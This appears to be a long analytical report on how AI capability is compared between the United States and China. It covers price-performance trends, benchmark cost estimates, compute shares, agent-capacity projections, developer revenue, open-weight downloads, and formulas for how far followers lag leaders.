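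Changing the comparison model makes far more difference. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), the light American model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*, the larger GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task and Luna cost 80% less, or about 21 cents. The day before DeepSeek released V4 Flash, OpenAI cut Luna's prices by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). If Luna's cost per task fell in proportion, it was about 4 cents, one and a half times V4 Flash's.

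| How many times dearer than DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 (score 56) | GPT-5.6 Luna (score 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Per token written | 89 | 4 |
| Per task | 64 | 1.5 |

Almost all of the hundredfold advantage disappears once the American model is about as capable as the Chinese one. But V4 Flash entered Arena's ranking for web-page design ahead of Opus 4.8, so a customer who wants only web pages may get close to the full discount. V4 Flash was also unusually cheap for a Chinese model. On the August chart, the Chinese models MiniMax-M3, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 had similar or lower scores and cost about ten times as much.

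### How fast prices fall

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They worked out the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004, about 725 times less when calculated from unrounded costs.

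Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. After two years, the decline slows to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one at a given level, and that competitors and better technology then push the price down quickly.

These rates convert a price advantage into a time lag. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a tenfold drop takes almost 11 months, and V4 Flash's 1.5-fold advantage over Luna in August equalled about two months of decline. At 75-fold a year, a tenfold advantage lasts about six months.

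Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year. They collected historical token prices and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. They then kept only the models that were on the line of best score for cost when they came out, and fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · (score) + β₂ · (time)

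where β₂ is the rate at which cost changes over time for a fixed score. (The score goes in on a stretched scale, so that a step from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%.) Their estimates were a 5.3-fold fall a year on GPQA-Diamond, 11.7-fold on practice problems for AIME and 4.7-fold on a software-repair benchmark. The last rests on 13 data points, and its 90% interval includes no fall at all.

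The two studies' rates differ partly because they cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues used prices from April 2024 to November 2025, while Roodman and Bye covered about three years up to 2026. The equation also gives a single rate for all levels of performance, so it combines newly available capabilities with older ones whose prices had already dropped. When Gundlach and colleagues split GPQA-Diamond into bands, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest, a wider gap than the one between the two headline figures. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how soon a particular capability will become cheap.

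Both studies count the tokens a model needs for a task, while an earlier study by Epoch AI tracked the price of a million tokens. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the price of matching GPT-4 Turbo fell from $15 per million tokens in November 2023 to $0.18 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Gundlach and colleagues report that prices in the Epoch AI study fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year. They attribute part of the difference from their own results to reasoning models, which may have a lower price per token but use many more tokens.

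They also tried to separate the effect of better technology from that of lower profit margins. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. Open-weight prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA-Diamond and the AIME problems. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, leaving a little over threefold a year for better algorithms. Prices for all models fell only slightly faster than open-weight prices on GPQA-Diamond, but 2.5 times as fast on the AIME problems, which may mean that closed developers were accepting lower margins.

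### Who is cheapest at each level

The table lists the cheapest model at four levels of difficulty in the second half of 2026. Artificial Analysis changed its tests between August and late September, so the scores of 50 and 52 are on different scales, and the 52 is harder to reach than it looks.

| Level | Cheapest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on GPQA-Diamond, July | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.0004 a question |
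| 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, August | V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | about $0.03 a task |
| 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, September | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | $0.72 a task |
| Highest score on the index, November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | no other model reaches it |

On the August chart that Willison described, the Chinese model V4 Flash was the only model at the cheap end of the line showing the best score at each cost. By 17 November no Chinese developer had a model on that line. A year earlier, on GPQA-Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues had found that open-weight models made up most of the low- and mid-cost part of the line and closed models made up the top. The tests are different, but smaller models from the American frontier companies seem to have replaced open-weight models at the cheap end.

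OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol is the clearest example. Artificial Analysis scored it at 57, level with GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra had been OpenAI's best model only about ten weeks earlier, so the price of that performance fell by about 85% in less than a quarter. That is faster than the 66% quarterly decline Roodman and Bye found for newly reached performance levels, although it is a single case.

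Most of the saving comes from Sol's token prices, which are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's ($2 and $10 per million, against $10 and $50). The rest came from using fewer tokens or from cheaper cached text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both new models get better results with fewer output tokens.

A cheaper model isn't always better value, even within one company. In July OpenAI sold three versions of GPT-5.6. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every setting of Terra, the middle version, some setting of Luna or Sol scored higher at the same cost or matched its score for less.

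Customers who need the most capable models have to pay whatever one or two companies charge. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than their predecessors.

### Subsidies and profit margins

The most obvious objection to all these figures is that part of the fall in price is a subsidy from investors. Nils Lehr made this argument in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, saying that AI companies have been selling at a loss and that the curve would be much flatter if the losses were added back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that with enough usage "we do not need to be a gigantically high-margin business", according to Axios. But thin margins don't mean that a company is selling below cost. It can profit on every token and still lose money overall because it is also paying to train the next model.

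OpenAI said it could cut GPT-5.6 prices in July because it had made the systems that run the models more efficient. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* describes OpenAI's account of how GPT-5.6 had optimised its own serving. If these efficiency gains explain the whole price cut, OpenAI's own costs fell too. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because only OpenAI runs the model.

Anyone can check what an open-weight model costs to run by renting chips, running the model and adding up the bill. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips in April but used DeepSeek's listed prices for the cost comparison. CAISI's own bill would have shown what the model costs to run, whatever DeepSeek charged. A subsidised price is as good as any other low price for a customer, but only the running cost matters to a country that wants to know how much work it can get from a fixed number of chips.

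### Limits on tokens

Every cost figure also depends on when the tester stops a model. CAISI allowed each attempt a million tokens on its hacking challenges and half a million on software repair, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others. A model that needs more tokens than that to succeed is marked as failing, and its cost is capped. Raising the limit would increase both its score and its cost, and could change which model delivers more capability per dollar.

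Costs can be high when spending has no limit. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the abstract puzzle test that CAISI uses. They also found that the cost of running a benchmark's record-holding model has risen three- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any given score has fallen. New records require bigger models and longer reasoning, and the extra tokens have more than offset the lower prices.

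### The cost of checking

The cost-of-pass formula includes the cost of running the model but not the cost of checking its answers. Erol and colleagues demonstrated the problem by having Llama 3.1 8B guess at random on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. Guessing cost $0.0002 per correct answer, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine entry. By the formula, the guessing model was the best value of any tested, although nobody could have used its answers without already knowing which were right.

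If checking an answer costs k and the customer checks every attempt, the cost per solved task becomes (C + k) / R. With checks at $5 each, a solved task costs $16.67 with A and $7.33 with B, so B's advantage shrinks from seventeenfold to a little over twofold. Once a check costs more than $47, A is cheaper. When checks are very expensive, the price of the model hardly matters, and the more reliable model costs less per solved task.

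Much professional work is expensive to check. Mira, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, called the full cost of usable work, including retries and the person who signs off, "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. No study cited here has measured that cost, but it would fall more slowly than the model's price if the cost of checking stayed the same. Suppose an attempt costs $10, a check costs $5 and the model always succeeds. If the model's price fell 13-fold, the total would fall only 2.6-fold, from $15 to $5.77.

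### Tasks that no model can do

A task has no market price until some model can do it. The 13-fold annual fall is measured from the moment a model first reaches a score, so it leaves out the most valuable step, when a task first becomes possible. Erol and colleagues fill part of this gap by including a human expert, so that the gain from a new model is the difference between its cost and the expert's. The expert was still needed on four of their six benchmarks, each of which had at least one problem that no model solved.

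Erol and colleagues acknowledge that the expert baseline doesn't work for problems that experts can't reliably solve. If neither a person nor a model can do the work, it has no finite cost, and price-performance can't rank anyone until a model succeeds.

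## Who puts the most capability to work?

The United States has far more chips for running AI than China, and the leading American companies earn about ten times as much from AI as their Chinese rivals. Chinese models lead in downloads, and in the autumn DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter. Outsiders can't see how many tasks any of these models complete, so every ranking of deployed capability uses a substitute measure such as chips, accounts, tokens, revenue or downloads.

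### From chips to tasks

The most work that a stock of chips can do in a day is

tasks per day = chips × tokens per chip per second × 86,400 ÷ tokens per task

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Take 1,000 chips that each process 1,000 tokens a second, and tasks that need a million tokens each. Together the chips get through a million tokens a second, which is one task a second, or 86,400 tasks a day.

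Two of the terms depend on the model as well as the hardware. A smaller model needs fewer calculations per token, so the same chip can process more tokens per second. If a smaller model runs at 10,000 tokens a second on each chip, the 1,000 chips complete 864,000 tasks a day. If it also needs half as many tokens per task, they complete 1.7 million a day. A developer with the larger model would need 20,000 chips to match that.

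Failures reduce these totals. At a million tokens a task, the 1,000 chips solve about 78,000 tasks a day with the larger model if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 518,000 with the cheaper one if it succeeds 60% of the time. The cheaper model's higher volume doesn't help on tasks that only the larger model can do.

The formula gives an upper limit. Chips process input text much faster than they generate output, and giving each user faster replies reduces the total number of tokens each chip produces. Some chips stand idle at night. Developers also reserve many chips for research and training, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates the compute that each leading developer uses separately from the compute it owns.

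### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate relies mainly on customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so these records show where they go next. The gap is growing, and the American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

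China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but the average chip there has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Counting chips therefore makes China's share of computing power look almost twice as large as it is.

Smuggling, by contrast, could make China's share higher than the customs-based figure. Epoch AI estimates that, through 2025, smugglers brought China chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, an older chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all China's compute. If the customs-based figure missed all of those chips, China's true share would be about 14%, still only a fifth of the American share.

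Spending gives a rough check. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, a ratio of about nine to one. Bank of America had put Chinese investment as high as $98 billion, which would make the ratio less than four to one. The customs estimate, about seven to one, falls between these two ratios.

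Where AI compute is located differs from who owns it, although the figures look similar. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but some of their data centres are abroad, and they rent out much of their compute. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that users other than the top AI developers had a large part of the world's AI compute.

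### Horinger and Colossus 2

The Huawei Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Its computers draw 170 megawatts, and it cost about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 would therefore have the computing power of over a million H100s.

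Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips at Horinger. Epoch AI checks satellite images for signs that a building is running, such as spinning cooling fans and parked cars. It then estimates which Huawei chips are inside and assumes about 76% of the racks are full. These assumptions could be far off, but they are very unlikely to be wrong by enough to close a fourteenfold gap.

Horinger had the computing power of 19,000 H100s in June 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028. But Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, about 25 times Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

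Comparing only the biggest sites overstates the gap between the countries. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, while the United States as a whole has about seven times China's. China probably spreads its chips over more, smaller sites, which matters more for training a very large model than for serving customers.

### Why raw compute is a poor guide to output

The number of tokens a chip produces depends on its memory as well as its raw compute, the number of calculations it can do per second. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored record of the conversation from memory, and it often spends longer waiting for this data than calculating. Long conversations make this worse. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, they take up so much of a chip's fast memory that the operator has to move part of the record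 to slower memory.

Epoch AI therefore built an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of raw compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

The 72% and 10% figures are shares of raw compute, so the split in inference capacity could be different. The newest chips go mostly to American companies, which would widen the gap. But Nvidia's H20, designed for China to comply with American export controls, calculates much more slowly than an H100 but has faster memory, so it is better at running models than its raw compute suggests. The net effect is unclear.

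### How many agents could the chips run?

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the new chips could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, limits how many chips the industry can produce. So they converted projected shipments of that memory from 2025 through 2027 into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

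The result is 30 to 170 million agents running at once on today's most capable models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The choice of model matters more than any other assumption. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a difference of between 32 and 63 times. Dividing the chips between the two countries in proportion to their shares of compute since 2022 gives a rough idea of what each could run:

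| Agents running at once | United States (72%) | China (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 22 to 43 million | not available to run |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.4 billion | 190 million |

If each country ran its own developer's model, China would have at least four times as many agents as the United States, with a seventh of the compute, but its agents would fail at much of what Fable 5 can do. American operators can also run DeepSeek's model, since its weights are public, while Chinese operators can't run Anthropic's. The table assumes that Huawei's chips run DeepSeek's model as efficiently as Nvidia's do, which favors China.

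These are estimates of what chips could do if operators ran agents on all of them all the time. Many of the chips don't exist yet, and data centres may not be ready when they arrive. To estimate revenue, Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of the compute would serve paying customers. On that assumption, the estimate of 30 to 170 million agents falls to 6 to 34 million. The hours are also a poor measure of quality. In November, Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

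Customers may not want so many agents. At current prices, the paid fifth of the compute would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Duane McMullen, a reader, objected that prices have been halving every quarter. Five more halvings would cut the revenue from the same work to between $80 and $170 billion. But prices fall partly because newer models need less compute, so the same chips would also do more work.

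Li and Bye think a glut of agents is possible, but Epoch AI has also argued that a shortage of compute is probably near if demand for tokens keeps growing as it has, especially for agents with long histories. The number of chips will be a fair guide to the work they do in a shortage, when nearly every available chip is busy, but not in a glut, when some are idle for lack of customers.

### Accounts and tokens

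Personal agents, which act on a user's behalf through email, shopping sites and other accounts, show how hard it is to estimate the amount of work AI does from its number of users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent Muse in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened its own personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). An account might handle a hundred errands a day or none after the first week. Ten million agents running nonstop would work as many hours as about 42 million employees, but ten million people who each ask for one errand a week would keep very few chips busy.

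Token counts are a closer measure of work, because chips are kept busy by processing tokens. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in 30 days, according to China Daily, or about 33 million a second. That would take about 33,000 chips at 1,000 tokens per chip per second, or 3,300 at 10,000. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 chips in a single quarter. The most-used model on OpenRouter therefore accounts for a very small part of what the world's chips could do, and its ranking there is weak evidence of use elsewhere.

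A token isn't a fixed amount of work, either. Of the 540,000 tokens in the agent task priced earlier, 500,000 came from the cache and needed little computation, but a token count would include them all. Wordy models also inflate the count. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote almost three times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra for the same score, so counting tokens written would make it appear to have done almost three times as much work.

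### Revenue and use by firms

Six leading Chinese developers together earn about $11 billion a year from AI, against $105 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stewart.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue, October 2026 ($ billions) | Share of the eight companies' total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 56% |
| OpenAI | 40 | 34% |
| ByteDance | 4.0 | 3% |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2% |
| Z.ai | 1.8 | 2% |
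| Moonshot | 1.0 | 1% |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 1% |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 1% |

Revenue is good evidence that somebody found the work worth paying for, but it favours companies with high prices. At the summer costs given earlier, $1.78 a task for Claude Opus 4.8 and about $0.028 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Anthropic's $65 billion and DeepSeek's $1 billion would each pay for about 36 billion tasks a year. Price alone can therefore produce a revenue gap that large. These figures don't estimate actual sales, since both companies have several models and Anthropic sells many subscriptions. V4 Flash also scored lower on the index.

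Revenue comparisons also depend on accounting. In September, several outlets put OpenAI's annual revenue at $70 billion. Axios later reported that this was about $20 billion too high because it counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's revenue may have matched or exceeded Anthropic's, so the order of the top two rows is uncertain. Such adjustments are much too small to close the gap between the American and Chinese companies.

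Revenue leaves out free use, which may be a larger share of total use in China. Luong notes that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software, and ByteDance and Alibaba also make money from AI indirectly, through advertising and cloud services. American companies also offer free AI, such as the AI features in Google search. Agents that do research inside the companies also bring in no direct revenue.

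Surveys of firms should measure use at work most directly, but those for the two countries contradict one another. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compare China with the "G7+", the rich democracies of the G7 and their partners. They rate the two sides level on models, the G7+ well ahead in cloud infrastructure and in digital applications and services, and China well ahead in connected devices. This plausibly describes where firms in each place use AI. Figures for data-centre chips, tokens and model revenue would miss much of China's strength, because a model built into a car or a factory robot can run on the machine's own processor without sending tokens anywhere.

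China's government wants more of this kind of use. Its "AI+ Initiative" of August 2025 sets targets for building AI into industry, science and public services, and Luong reports that Beijing subsidises access to models. Targets and subsidies are evidence of intent, but firms may do very little with a subsidised model.

### Downloads and derivatives

Chinese developers' clearest lead is in open-weight models. According to Luong, Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face by March 2026, and other people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of its models. She describes a loop in which low prices and open weights bring users, the users improve the models, and the improvements bring more users.

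Download counts don't measure use, however. One company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a student may download ten to compare them and never open them again. Automated systems can download the same file every time they start up. The counts also give equal weight to a tiny model that runs on a phone and one that needs a rack of chips. Derivatives are better evidence of use because each one takes some effort to make, but their total doesn't show how many anyone uses.

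Closed models can't be downloaded, so a ranking by downloads excludes Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. It can show which open-weight developer is most popular, but it can't compare the use of open-weight models with the use of closed ones.

### Who gets the credit for an open-weight model?

When an American company runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own chips in Virginia, the work could count toward Alibaba, China, or the company and the United States. For deployed capability, the best answer is whoever runs the model, because the operator pays for the chips, chooses the tasks and keeps the results. Alibaba usually doesn't know about the work and can't stop it, because it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

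Each chip can do only one thing at a time, so a count of deployment by operator also adds up to the world's total without double counting. A count by developer can't be compared with a country's stock of chips, since most of the chips behind it may be in other countries. OpenRouter's figures have this problem. The marketplace passes requests to companies that host a model, so some of DeepSeek's 85 trillion tokens may have run on chips in the United States. Epoch AI notes that the big American clouds host open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

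The developer arguably deserves some credit. Luong argues that wide use gives Chinese developers faster improvement and a say in technical standards, and some of them collect licence fees. Foreign users may also come to rely on them for the next version. These benefits are real, but they are influence rather than work, and downloads and derivatives already give a rough measure of influence. Also adding foreign users' tasks to China's total would credit China with work that Americans paid for and used.

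But when the developer runs the model itself, the work counts toward the developer's country. If an American uses DeepSeek's own app, DeepSeek can see the requests and cut the user off, so the work counts toward China. Anthropic likewise keeps control of Claude when the model runs on Amazon's chips, because Amazon can't change it or keep offering it without Anthropic's consent.

Operators don't always own their chips or run them at home. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American owner, three countries have a claim to that computing power. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, handle a similar problem by recording a company's headquarters separately from where its activity happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while activity in Vietnam accounts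 for four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither link alone "establishes government control".

Work done on the Malaysian chips counts as the Chinese operator's, because the operator chose the tasks. But the American owner could end the rental, and Malaysia's government could close the site, so China has less secure control of that capacity than of Horinger. National totals should therefore assign capacity to the operator's country and list capacity on foreign soil separately. By that rule, Chinese open-weight models that foreigners run on their own chips add nothing to China's deployed capability. If use of these models abroad is distributed in the same way as the chips, they add the most to the United States' total.

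## Does a lead on one measure carry over to the others?

The company with the best model can usually use it to build a cheap one, so a lead in peak capability often becomes a lead in price-performance within months. Turning a price-performance lead into a capability lead is harder. Low prices have brought Chinese developers many users, but little of the revenue and few of the chips they would need to train the best model. How long a lead in peak capability lasts depends mostly on how much more the leader spends and on how fast training gets cheaper.

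### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what falling costs do to leaders and followers. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware prices determine how many computing operations, b, the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance, p, those operations produce:

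b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Each improvement has two effects. It lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also raises the performance that a given sum buys for every developer, including the largest (the performance effect).

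Suppose a capability costs $5 billion to train today, efficiency improves tenfold a year, and three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million on training.

| | Cost of the capability | Who can afford it | What the largest budget buys, at today's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $5 billion | nobody | $1 billion of training |
| After 1 year | $500 million | the largest | $10 billion |
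| After 2 years | $50 million | the largest and the middle one | $100 billion |
| After 3 years | $5 million | all three | $1 trillion |

When the smallest developer reaches the capability, the largest can train a model that would cost $1 trillion today, 200 times the price of the capability the smallest has just reached. These numbers are invented, but at any steady rate of improvement, followers keep reaching the leader's old levels while the leader keeps advancing.

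The model covers the cost of making an AI system but not the cost of using it, and one can fall while the other rises. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B was more capable than Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. But it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

### How many months behind?

The same reasoning gives a formula for the lag. If the leader spends R times as much as the follower, its newest model costs R times the follower's budget. Should efficiency improve by a factor of g each year, the cost falls by g^t after t years, and the follower can afford the model once g^t equals R. In months,

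lag = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

Because of the logarithm, a hundredfold spending gap gives only twice the lag of a tenfold one.

Estimating g is the hard part. Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. A common later estimate of the gain from better algorithms is threefold a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines this with 1.3-fold a year from cheaper hardware.

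Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the approach behind Epoch AI's index, and then fitted

C = k · ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms. To find k, which is how much extra compute helps, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta had trained several sizes with the same recipe, so only the compute differed. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model and see how fast it rose at the frontier.

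The three Llama generations gave very different values of k, and the yearly gain could be anywhere from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also left out models trained on other models' outputs, so their sixfold estimate fits a developer working from scratch better than a follower that can learn from a stronger model.

A cruder method better measures how much easier it becomes for followers to catch up. It tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. For models released between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how the different scores are averaged. This estimate counts everything that makes catching up easier, including learning from stronger models. It probably overstates the gain, because developers tune newer models more closely to the tests, and newer models reason longer before they answer, which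 shifts some of the compute from training to use.

| Estimate | Gain a year | Lag at a tenfold spending gap |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7-fold | over 4 years |
| Older estimate, algorithms only | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Most capable models (Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Models with the best algorithms (Ho and colleagues) | 9-fold | 13 months |
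| Catching up, low estimate | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Catching up, high estimate | 60-fold | 7 months |

A tenfold gap is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, which matches the bottom row.

The match is partly luck. If the true ratio is 30 to 1, the bottom row becomes ten months. It's also unclear whether the ratio should include the many experiments developers pay for before the final training run. Epoch AI has separated the two costs for MiniMax and Z.ai, using accounts both companies published when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Few other Chinese developers publish comparable accounts, so the lags in the table are illustrations.

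### Growing budgets

The formula assumes that spending stays constant, and it hasn't. For the most compute-intensive models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Pilz and colleagues expected such growth to widen the leaders' advantage. Whether it does depends on the follower. If the follower's compute grows by a factor of c each year, the lag becomes

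lag = 12 × ln(R) / (ln(g) + ln(c))

where R is now the ratio of compute. With a tenfold gap and a sixfold gain in efficiency, a follower whose compute never grows is 15 months behind. A follower whose compute grows fivefold a year, as fast as the leader's, is 8 months behind. The gap in capability is the same size, but both developers cover it faster.

The figures from Ho and colleagues give nearly the same answer by a different method. On their scale, ten times the compute adds 0.39 points (0.168 × ln 10) and the frontier rises by 0.55 points a year, so a tenfold gap in compute equals about eight and a half months of progress. That is close to the observed average, and the calculation doesn't depend on a 60-fold gain or any copying.

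If the follower's compute stays flat while the leader's grows fivefold, after a year the ratio is 50 to 1 and the lag is 26 months. China is probably between these cases. The American share of new AI compute has been rising, so Chinese compute seems to be growing more slowly. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

### Secret methods and released weights

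Pilz and colleagues also start by assuming that every developer gets each improvement immediately. But they point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. A secret method that makes the leader's training three times as efficient has the same effect as tripling its budget. It would lengthen a 15-month lag to 23 months at a sixfold yearly gain.

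The secrecy has been one-sided in 2025 and 2026, with Chinese developers publishing technical reports on their methods. Many of these methods save scarce compute. DeepSeek's V3.2 uses less computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to all the others. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Fortune that such methods cut the complexity of the calculation by an order of magnitude (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Moonshot has trained a model directly in 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but take up less memory.

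American companies can adopt the methods in these reports without publishing their own. A published method that helps everyone equally speeds up the whole field, which shortens the lag in months but leaves the leader just as far ahead in capability. A method narrows the capability gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot.

A follower that uses released weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to scaling01. At half a byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which is too much for a laptop.

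### When better stops being useful

A lead also shrinks when a task reaches what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where further improvement no longer matters to users. Software has recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the richest developer has almost nothing to gain there, and everyone else has caught up.

Routine programming may be getting close to such a ceiling. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which measures companies' use of AI, told Fortune that Chinese models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks the firm tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar figure, around 70%, from Li Jianian, a Chinese entrepreneur in Los Angeles, for his own work with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

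Suppose a company sends that 75% to a Chinese model and the rest to an American one. If every task costs the same on a given model, its bill falls by 60%. The real saving would be smaller, since the hardest tasks tend to cost the most and the company has to work out in advance which tasks are hard. Both percentages are rough impressions. Kanitkar said American models keep an advantage on the most complex work. As models improve, people bring them harder tasks, so even if other models come to do today's work as well as the leader's, the leader may soon regain its advantage.

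Even at a performance ceiling, a leader can keep its customers through habit or by building its model into products they already use. Pilz and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all effect and cite Google's addition of its chatbot to search. OpenRouter is unlikely to show this effect because customers there can easily switch models. Liu reports that eight of the ten most-used models on the platform in August were Chinese, yet Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. Because customers could easily switch, their higher spending on American models in most categories suggests that they stayed for quality.

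### From the best model to a cheap one

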